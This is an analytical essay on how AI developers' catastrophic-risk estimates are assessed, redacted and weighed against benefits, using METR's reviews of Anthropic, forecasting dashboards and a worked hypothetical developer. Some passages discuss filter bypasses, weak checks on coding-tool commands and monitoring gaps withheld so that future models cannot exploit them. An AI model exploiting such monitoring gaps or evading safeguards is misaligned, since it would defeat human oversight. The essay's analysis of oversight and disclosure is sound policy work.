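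Unreleased models explain part of the difference. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. Including the internal models raised an estimate based on test scores from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the higher figure. That interval includes 1.7, so the internal scores strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration more than they changed the estimate.

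METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions, but accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The public now has an outside assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research, but has to take it on trust.

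### Forecasts that nobody can redact

An outsider who uses only public information doesn't have this problem. METR has tested models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba (which develops Qwen), without their involvement. Such testing works when anyone can obtain the model, but it doesn't show how a company trains its next one or guards against theft.

The Forecasting Research Institute estimates the probability of catastrophe from public information. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an AI capability index, with at most one from each model family. The models forecast many kinds of harm over periods from six months to the end of the century, and the dashboard shows the median of their forecasts.

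| Period | Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity |
|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definitions are clear and its forecasts are easy to update, which is more than any developer offers. It can also ask a model hundreds of questions, including how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed a level of progress that it gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, its forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high.

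The models' estimates add 0.46 percentage points of risk between September 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of about 0.14 a year. That is 14 times the risk they estimate for the first 12 months. Either the models predict that AI will soon become much more dangerous, or they handle short and long periods inconsistently, and the totals alone aren't enough to determine which.

The institute argues that such forecasts deserve trust, citing an AI model that matched superforecasters in July on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test. But a test can only score a forecast once the answer is known, so forecasts for 2050 cannot be scored yet. A model could predict elections and prices very well and still be wrong about a kind of event that has never happened. The dashboard's 6% for 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' figure for a similar catastrophe, and neither the models nor the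 experts have a record on such questions that would show which estimate is more accurate.

The forecasters' independence is also questionable. At launch, two of the four models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so the companies whose products might cause the catastrophe had trained all the forecasters. There is no sign that either company tried to influence the answers, but a developer could unintentionally lower the dashboard's figure by training its model to sound calm about AI.

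The dashboard covers AI as a whole, which is its main limit for accountability. A regulator can compare its rough figure with the developers' own claims, but can't use it to tell whether Northfield is safer than Southmoor.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

Assessors with internal access know much more, but developers decide who gets it. A developer can therefore influence the published estimate even if the assessors are completely honest and don't know why they were chosen. Suppose five assessors would put Northfield's yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 3,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 100. If Northfield can guess from their past work who is the most optimistic, it can hire that assessor and publish a figure ten times lower than the middle one.

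In autumn 2026, several developers promised to let outsiders work inside their companies as "embedded evaluators". Dario Amodei proposed the idea in a September essay and committed Anthropic to it, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Leading developers then signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for independent external auditors.

Anthropic has gone furthest, giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams in October. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. CNA reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights, and those that do narrow reviews, such as SecureBio, need permission to publish.

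OpenAI tested a more restrictive arrangement from July to August, before these promises. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who was escorted on site and used devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, of which the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. Both nonprofits expect more openness in future.

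UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators permanently place inspectors in the largest banks. The access may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement without a regulator's approval, whereas a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors.

METR is funded by donors and doesn't accept money for its risk assessments, which removes one reason to please developers, though companies do give it free access to their models. If its donors are worried about AI, they may create a weaker pressure to overstate risks. But METR has repeatedly agreed that Anthropic's risks were low, which suggests that it doesn't simply look for bad news.

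Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. This seems right. If a consultancy earned $5 million for assessing Northfield and $200 million from helping clients use Heron, a harsh assessment would put at risk income worth forty times its fee.

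A regulator could fix much of this by choosing the assessor from an approved list and paying it from a levy on all developers. The assessor would also need a legal right of access, because even one that the developer doesn't pay will hesitate to offend a company that can shut it out. The list would be short at first. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Even with only two qualified assessors, it would be better for the regulator to choose between them than for the developer to do so.

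### Are several estimates better than one?

With several assessors, the result depends less on who chose each of them, and some of their errors cancel out. How many depends on whether the assessors make the same mistakes. Suppose each is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and a regulator combines n estimates by averaging their logarithms. If r is the share of the variance in their errors that they have in common, the combined estimate is typically wrong by a factor of

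10^√(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If four assessors' errors are unrelated (r = 0), the factor falls from 10 to about 3.2. If half the variance in their errors is shared, it falls only to about 6.2, and it would stay above 5 even with a thousand assessors.

AI forecasters probably share much of their information, since their developers train them on much of the same text. On the dashboard, the four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% with a median of 6%, so three of them must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Those three may be close only because the models learned from similar sources. A human assessor with different information would add more than a fifth model would.

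Discussion also makes assessors less independent. METR shared a chat channel with Anthropic during its reviews, and both sides revised their drafts, which corrected mistakes. But an assessor who has read the developer's estimate may find it hard to imagine one a hundred times higher. To avoid this, the developer and the assessor could each write down an estimate before seeing the other's, then exchange reasons and revise, as SaferAI's experts did.

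Northfield should still make its own estimate. It has the best information, and an estimate in its own name gives regulators and the public something to hold it to. An outsider with internal access, whom Northfield didn't choose, should make a second one. The outsider should start with the factors that Northfield has most reason to understate, such as safeguard failure. If the two estimates are still ten times apart after the discussion, Northfield should publish both, because an average would hide the disagreement.

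## What has to stay confidential, and what does that cost?

Assessors with internal access see material that the public doesn't, and some of it should stay secret. For example, an account of how a developer's biological filters fail could help someone get past them. But secrecy can also hide a weak argument, so readers need to know why a developer is withholding something and how much it affects the estimate.

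### Five reasons for withholding

A developer might withhold part of a risk model for any of five reasons, and each justifies withholding different things.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What the developer can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | How an attack would work, and which ways past the safeguards work best | The probability of an attack and the average failure rate of the safeguards |
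| Security of the developer's own systems | Gaps in monitoring and details of access controls | How much activity the monitoring covers and how often it catches test attacks |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, the size of a model and customers' names | The risk estimate and the results of safeguard tests |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers' advice and information that a contract protects | The estimate and the evidence for it |
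| Embarrassment | Nothing | Everything |

A developer that fears a lawsuit over its risk estimate has a motive to withhold it, but the people the developer might harm have a stronger claim to know it. A company that removes a passage to avoid embarrassment will cite "security" or "trade secrets", and a reader who can't see the passage can't tell whether that is the real reason.

### Why a total is safer to publish than a breakdown

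A terrorist learns almost nothing useful from Northfield's estimate that Heron will lead to 0.002 biological attacks a year. The three factors behind it (two attempts a year, a 5% chance that safeguards fail and a 2% chance of success) don't help much either.

Publishing a breakdown of the 5%, however, could raise the risk. Suppose Northfield's testers tried ten methods of getting past the filters equally often. Nine methods each worked 1% of the time and the tenth worked 41% of the time, for an average of 5%. If Northfield published all ten results, every attacker would choose the tenth method. The filters' failure rate would rise to 41% and the risk to 0.0164 attacks a year, about eight times the original estimate and more than three times Northfield's tolerance of 0.005.

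This justifies secrecy only until Northfield fixes the weakness. A patient attacker could try all ten methods and find the best one without help, so the 5% average already understated the risk. An independent assessor therefore needs to see the breakdown, even if the public doesn't.

The same applies to the 2% chance of success. A list of the laboratory steps at which people most often fail would show an attacker where to look for help. Northfield can show that list only to reviewers and still publish the 2%, the range around it and how many experts it consulted.

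Even a total can reveal confidential information if the developer updates it often enough. If Northfield updated its estimate every day and the figure suddenly rose tenfold, attackers would know that a safeguard had just failed. Publishing on fixed dates reduces this problem.

### What Anthropic and Meta withhold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic usually marks where it has removed text and gives either public safety or intellectual property as the reason. For public safety, it withholds part of its process for vetting customers who may use its models without the biological filters, part of its description of how it looks for leaked access, a whole section on safeguards, and an appendix.

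Anthropic still publishes several useful figures about these safeguards. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters, and a few hundred other users have exemptions, not counting government users with security clearances. An outsider could use these numbers to begin estimating the risk that an attacker steals an exempt user's access. Anthropic also pays up to $45,000 for a new method that defeats the filters across many questions.

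Anthropic's redaction of one attack route is harder to accept. It lists eight ways in which an attacker might get lasting help with a weapon, but prints only "[redacted]" for the seventh and gives no reason. It considers this route less likely than the first route, but a reader can't tell how much less. Anthropic could have rated the route's contribution to the risk without describing it. A developer with a numeric estimate could do the same. For instance, it could publish that an undisclosed route accounts for 0.0003 of the 0.002 attacks a year it expects.

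Anthropic doesn't seem to remove text just because it is embarrassing. It admits that its employees' checks on commands from its coding tool appear weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, and that it took longer than it had hoped to fix some ways past its filters. It doesn't say how long those fixes took, although that information would probably help readers more than attackers.

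By August, Anthropic was also withholding information from AI models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it omitted specific monitoring weaknesses from the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A future model that had read about a gap in its monitoring could exploit it. This is a good reason for secrecy, but any public criticism of the monitoring may also end up in training data.

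Meta withholds detail at an earlier stage, when it describes the threats. In its July 2025 framework, Meta named threat scenarios and gave examples of the abilities that would enable them, but the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta deliberately left out how each scenario could be carried out. This avoids giving the public something close to instructions for an attack. Meta could still have named the broad stages of an attack, as xAI did in its framework, and given a probability for each.

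The institute also found that Anthropic had shared its list of weapons-related capabilities of concern only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Without the list, outsiders couldn't tell whether a new model had any of the capabilities that were supposed to trigger stronger safeguards.

### What METR said about the missing passages

METR (2025) found in October that the redactions in Anthropic's trial report were justified on balance. It examined five more redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate report nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February risk report.

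METR asked what kind of material each redaction covered, whether the stated reason for it was right, whether it fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. It concluded that publishing the five redacted passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm to itself. It also found that one of the four passages withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

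This is more informative than Anthropic's labels alone, but METR's statement doesn't cover the redactions about chemical and biological weapons, which include the seventh route, or material that Anthropic never put in the report. METR received extra information in private messages and didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published it. Unlike redactions, such omissions aren't visible to readers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic's risk reports still rest largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

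Some of that private information was relevant to a claim in the report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to the previous model that the older model's good behaviour was reassuring. METR, which had learned privately how the scale and training had changed, thought the changes might be too large for strong reassurance. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, and METR reworded this point to reveal less. METR says the omitted detail didn't support any of its major conclusions. Readers can see that the two organisations disagreed, but they can't see the evidence that would show who was right.

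Anthropic used an AI model to check its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and wrote that the check had failed to run on a "small minority" of them. METR reported more precisely that the check had failed to run on 4%, and that people had since looked at the unchecked tasks. If the figure was harmless enough for METR to publish, Anthropic could have published it too.

### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

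The United States faced a similar choice over chemical accidents in 1999. That June, plants with large amounts of very hazardous chemicals had to file plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan included a worst-case analysis of how far a release could spread and how many people lived within that distance.

FindLaw's *Don't Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* describes a concern that publishing some of this information would expose plants to terrorism. A searchable national database would have let anyone rank plants by the number of people an attack could harm. In August 1999, Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which stopped officials from releasing the analyses freely. A year later, EPA and the Department of Justice issued a rule on how the public could see them.

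The government set up 55 reading rooms across the country, according to EPA. Visitors can take notes but not copies. They can read the plans for plants near where they live or work, plus those for ten others a month. Roughly 15,000 plants had filed plans, so one person reading ten a month would need 125 years to read them all. Many plants also had to hold a public meeting within 180 days of the law, according to NACWA's *New Requirements For Some POTWs to Hold Public Meetings* (1999), which was written for sewage works.

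In the Congressional Record, one supporter in the House of Representatives called the law a "balanced, bipartisan measure" that would keep local citizens informed while protecting national security. Right-to-know campaigners objected that publicity would push plants to store less of a dangerous chemical or switch to a safer one, which would protect people from both accidents and attacks.

The reading rooms work reasonably well for a resident who wants to know about one plant and can travel to a federal building, but badly for a researcher who wants to know which industries endanger the most people. A terrorist choosing a target needs the same comparison as the researcher. Congress partly recognised this problem and told EPA to give qualified researchers the full analyses, including plants' names, if they agreed not to pass them on.

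It is hard to know whether the restriction prevented any attacks. Such attacks are rare, so their absence is weak evidence that it did, and an attacker can find large chemical tanks without reading a worst-case analysis. The benefit campaigners expected from publicity is just as hard to measure, because the government never tried unrestricted publication.

Comparing AI developers creates the same conflict. A table showing whose safeguards fail most often would help customers and regulators, but it would also show attackers which model to use. An evaluator could reduce this danger by giving each developer a fixed time to improve its safeguards before the evaluator publishes the result. Developers, unlike chemical plants, can sometimes fix a weakness within days.

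### Nuclear plants after September 2001

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down its public website in October 2001 and later restored only part of the material. A year earlier, its safety advisers had wanted the public to have better access to plants' risk studies.

A serious argument for withholding the studies was that they identify the combinations of failures that would melt the core. Engineers use the studies to decide which pumps and rooms need more protection, and a saboteur could use them to choose targets. A plant's core damage frequency is much less useful to a saboteur, because it doesn't identify any equipment.

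The details that could help a saboteur had also helped critics such as Lochbaum, who couldn't have compared rooms and components if he'd had only the totals. Owners still have to report component failures, but outsiders can rarely see the current estimates to compare with those reports.

A US National Academies committee that studied the storage of used nuclear fuel for Congress concluded in 2005 that secrecy was also hindering work on possible vulnerabilities to terrorism. It wanted the Commission to share more of its analyses with plant operators and the makers of storage casks. Similarly, an AI developer that told no one about a new way to bypass its filters could leave its rivals exposed to the same method.

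The Commission also gives security faults colour ratings, but tells the public only whether a rating is green or something worse. People can therefore see that a plant has a security problem and ask whether the owner has fixed it, but they can't judge how serious the problem is.

### What outsiders can verify under each compromise

The simplest compromise is to give the public a summary and the regulator the full file, as the EU does. From the summary, outsiders can check the definitions, the arithmetic and whether the estimate is within the developer's tolerance, but not a claim such as "safeguards fail 5% of the time". They depend on the regulator having the staff and the will to check that against the evidence. The regulator could help by confirming publicly that each figure in the summary matches the full file. That would expose a misleading summary, though not a mistake that appears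 in both documents.

Cleared reviewers can go further, since they can repeat the calculation and attack the filters themselves, but they may be unable to explain what they find. Suppose a reviewer concludes that Northfield's safeguards fail 40% of the time. The reviewer should be free to publish that figure, and the resulting estimate of 0.016 attacks a year, even if the successful methods stay secret. Otherwise the public would see only Northfield's estimate of 0.002. A small group of cleared reviewers will also miss mistakes that a larger and more varied readership would catch.

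An assessor can instead state whether the redactions affect the conclusion. METR did this for four companies in its frontier risk report, writing that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions "except where explicitly noted". Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what counts as important. The statement would be more useful if the assessor also estimated the risk twice, once from public material alone and once from everything it has seen. If the first estimate is 0.002 attacks a year and the second is 0.006, readers know that the secret material triples the estimated risk, without knowing what that material is. The assessor would need to wait before publishing if the gap came from a weakness that the developer hadn't yet fixed.

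Delayed release is the only one of these compromises that eventually lets everyone check the evidence. It especially suits safeguard failures, because a weakness is much less dangerous once the developer has repaired it. Anthropic's August disclosure of the gap in its biological filters came too late to affect earlier decisions, but it let readers see that the February assessment had rested on a false claim. Some details should never be published, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

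A delay gives the developer time to see what happens and rewrite awkward passages in the file. To rule this out, Northfield could give the full file to a regulator on the day it publishes the summary. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered a single word. When Northfield released the file two years later, anyone could recalculate the code to check that the file hadn't changed. A matching code wouldn't show that the original estimate was right.

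## Do numbers make the tradeoff between benefit and risk visible?

A developer that knowingly accepts some risk of catastrophe must think the benefits justify it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its AI development so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", meaning that society gains more from it than it loses. Anthropic didn't put a figure on the gains or the losses, so readers can't check this conclusion.

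### What Anthropic weighs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires every risk report to explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. The policy doesn't prescribe a method. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic says the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the overall ratings are words such as "very low".

In February, Anthropic counted as benefits only the good it could do because it is a leading developer, beyond what the industry does anyway. It listed three kinds of activity: supporting especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy, and informing governments and the public. Its examples include discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. These figures show how many people Anthropic reached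 but don't measure how much those people benefited.

The August report has a longer list, which according to thezvi includes delaying the release of a powerful model, refusing some surveillance and weapons work, supporting safety laws, and maintaining robust safeguards. Some of these may be counted twice. If Anthropic's safeguards make its own models less dangerous, its risk rating already reflects that, so the safeguards are a separate benefit only if other developers copy them.

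Anthropic also names a downside it can't measure. Its models may help rivals advance faster, because rivals can train on their outputs, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation. But Anthropic thinks it could also reduce risk, for instance by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic says it isn't obvious whether acceleration is good or bad overall. This is a large gap in a cost-benefit test, because speeding up the whole industry could matter more than anything else on the list.

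Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic still thought it passed the test in August but accepted that the balance could shift. In February, Anthropic had written that it might discuss the benefits in more detail if the risks rose. Waiting until then is sensible if the benefits are far larger than the risks, but readers can't tell whether they are.

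### The estimates Anthropic already makes

According to a footnote in the February report, Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages to decide which threats to prioritise. It defines expected damages as the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all harms. At other times it reasons informally. The report doesn't include the estimates.

The August report contains most of what a reader would need to make such an estimate for novel biological weapons. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic gives each hostile group a 1% to 10% chance of attempting to develop one, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use within a decade. The totals range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these figures for ten such groups.

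Anthropic also writes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. If the expected damages are $200 billion a year, the event would cost $20 trillion. Anthropic thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage, which is at least $200 trillion. Using $200 trillion, the expected damage is between $1 billion and $400 billion a year.

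This is the total danger from such weapons, not the part that Anthropic's models add. If those models accounted for a tenth of it, their share would be between $100 million and $40 billion a year. A benefit worth $5 billion a year would outweigh the bottom of that range but fall far short of the top. The calculation doesn't settle whether Anthropic passes its test, but it shows that the answer could depend on the probabilities of a few specific events.

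### A break-even calculation

Even a developer that can't estimate a risk precisely can work out how high the risk would have to be to cancel out the benefit. Suppose Northfield expects Heron to save 2,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but Heron also adds a small yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If every life counts equally, the break-even probability is

2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 5,000 a year

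| Yearly chance that Heron causes the pandemic | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved minus expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 |

Northfield could call all three probabilities "low", even though one release would do more good than harm, another would do as much good as harm, and the third would lead to a loss of 8,000 lives a year on average.

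The break-even figure also lets critics ask specifically whether the risk is above or below 1 in 5,000. Northfield's best guess isn't enough to answer that. Suppose its analysts are 90% confident that the risk is 1 in 10,000 but think there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 500. The average risk is then about 1 in 3,400, so Heron fails to break even, although the analysts think its risk is probably low enough.

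The benefit and the risk must also be measured against the same baseline. If rival models would save 1,900 of the 2,000 people anyway, Heron adds only 100 lives a year and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 100,000. A company that counted all 2,000 lives but only the risk its model added would make its product look far better than it is.

### When the alternative is a delay

So far, the calculation has compared releasing Heron with never releasing it. Northfield could also wait six months to improve the safeguards. Suppose a new model will replace Heron two years from now, regardless of when Northfield releases Heron, and the extra work would cut the yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000.

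| Decision | Lives saved over two years | Expected deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Release in six months | 3,000 | 375 | 2,625 |

Releasing now is better than never releasing, but waiting is better still. The delay leads to 1,000 deaths but prevents 1,625 expected deaths. Waiting would be worthwhile as long as it cut the yearly risk below 1 in 15,000.

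This assumes that Northfield can't improve the safeguards after release. If it could release Heron now and add the same improvements six months later, expected deaths would be 875 and the difference would rise to 3,125, making immediate release the best choice. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for an open-weight model, because Northfield can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

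Anthropic mostly compares its present course with giving up its place among the leading developers, which it writes would lose a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to do good. It might keep that place after a short delay, although GovAI notes that Anthropic expects to fall behind if it slows down while others don't. To justify a particular release, Anthropic would have to say how far behind it would fall if it delayed by several months and how much the extra time would improve safety.

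Anthropic has already chosen a middle course for one model. Axios reports that the company has no plan to release "Model 2", which appears to be stronger than its best public model, but isn't slowing development broadly. thezvi suggests several possible reasons, including that the model is too dangerous, that it would help rivals or that Anthropic built it for specialised internal work. Readers can't tell how Anthropic weighed these considerations from a single verdict on everything the company does.

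### How regulators put a price on safety

Regulators in other industries publish some of the values they use to weigh benefit against risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts a dollar value on avoiding radiation. It measures a population's total dose in person-rems, so 1,000 people who each receive a thousandth of a rem together receive one person-rem.

In 1995 the Commission set the value at $2,000 per person-rem. It multiplied $3 million, its value for preventing one death, by the roughly 7 in 10,000 chance that a person-rem causes a fatal cancer or comparable harm, and rounded the result. In 2022 it raised the value to just over $5,000, mainly because it now valued preventing a death at about $9 million.

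Suppose a new filter would cost $4 million and spare the public 1,000 person-rems. At the old value of $2,000 per person-rem, the benefit was $2 million, so the filter wasn't worth buying. At the new value, the benefit is more than $5 million, so it is. The risk hasn't changed, but the regulator has raised the dollar value it places on reducing it. Because the old figure was public, anyone could point out that it had stayed the same for 27 years while prices nearly doubled.

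A plant must provide what the Commission considers adequate protection, whatever the cost. The dollar value helps the Commission decide only on improvements beyond that.

British law is designed to give safety more weight than cost. In a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a safeguard costs £50 million and prevents ten deaths, and preventing each death is worth £2 million. The benefit is £20 million, so the safeguard fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, the limit is £60 million and the employer has to pay for the safeguard.

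The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law, hasn't fixed a single multiple, so the size of the bias is open to argument even though its direction is clear. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, nuclear inspectors suggested a multiple of up to three for risks to workers and between two and ten for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was.

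This rule suits AI safeguards that cost a developer money, but it works less well when a precaution itself leads to deaths. If a six-month delay to Heron led to 1,000 deaths among Northfield's patients and prevented only 400 expected deaths, a multiple of three would still require the delay, because 1,000 is less than three times 400.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same kind of reasoning to the whole world in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society chooses how long to use AI, and both the growth and the risk end when it stops. Jones chose these rates as an illustration, not a forecast.

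He also needs a value for what extinction would destroy. Drawing on estimates of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death, he assumes that a year of life today is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Society should keep using AI as long as

g > δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At the start, another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and costs 1% × 6, or 6%, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

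How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which Jones represents as γ. With a higher γ, the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With γ at 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, it should stop within five years. The benefit from consumption has a ceiling when γ is 2, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-off one-in-seven chance of extinction. People who agree about the dangers of AI could therefore disagree about whether to build it because they value wealth differently.

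The result is just as sensitive to the risk estimate. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the loss in the first year is 12% and the gain is only 10%, so society should never start using AI, whatever γ is. A verbal rating that covered both 1% and 2% would not show whether society should use AI for 40 years or not at all.

Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because they are then weighing years of life gained against years lost. Suppose someone has 40 years left and AI would raise that to 80. If they care only about their expected years of life, they should accept up to a 50% chance of dying immediately. Whether AI will cure diseases may therefore matter more to the decision than how much it adds to economic growth.

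In the simple model, society can't wait until AI is safer, so the model has the same weakness as comparing Heron's release with no release at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones adds the option of paying to lower the risk. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if future generations are given no weight.

### Who gains, who loses and who decides

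Jones's simple model treats humanity as one person who enjoys the growth and runs the risk. In reality, AI's benefits and risks fall on different people, and a total can hide this. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 people Heron saves each year live in rich countries, which have 15% of the world's population. Suppose also that a pandemic would kill people at the same rate everywhere. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the result is as follows.

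| Where people live | Lives saved a year | Expected deaths a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 1,800 | 150 | 1,650 |
| Other countries | 200 | 850 | −650 |
| World | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Heron passes the test for the world as a whole, but most people would be safer without it. Profits are even more concentrated. Anthropic's planned share sale would let more investors benefit, but a catastrophe would also harm people who own no shares. Northfield can't fix this unfairness by publishing a total, but it could publish the rows behind it so that people in other countries can see what it is asking them to accept.

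Developers can also overstate benefits more easily than they can prove them. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes impressive benefits. Security teams used its model Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. Clinic dashboards in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

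These uses are real, but none of the figures measures lives saved. To calculate that, Anthropic would need to know how many of the flaws criminals would otherwise have exploited, what health workers did with the time they saved, and whether another company's model could have done the same work. If Northfield's figure of 2,000 lives saved were really 500, the break-even risk would fall to 1 in 20,000, and Heron, with a risk of 1 in 10,000, would fail. An independent assessor should therefore examine the benefits as closely as the risks. Benefits are often easier to check, since researchers can compare clinics that use a model with clinics that don't.

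At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally judge whether the benefits justify the risks. thezvi sees some merit in Anthropic's case but points out that the company can't be objective about it. A precise-looking calculation could make this problem worse if it led people to treat the two executives' choice as arithmetic. A calculation also can't show that the people who would bear the risk have agreed to it.

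All these objections apply at least as strongly to a verdict without numbers. When Anthropic states that it passes a cost-benefit test, it has still weighed some people's gains against other people's risks, judged how large the benefits are and left the decision to its own executives. Readers can object to specific parts of Northfield's calculation, such as the 2,000 lives, the missing option of a delay or the losses in other countries, but they have to guess what went into Anthropic's verdict. Anthropic could make its verdict easier to challenge by publishing the rough estimates of expected damages that it already makes, with a range for each, and the benefits it sets against them.
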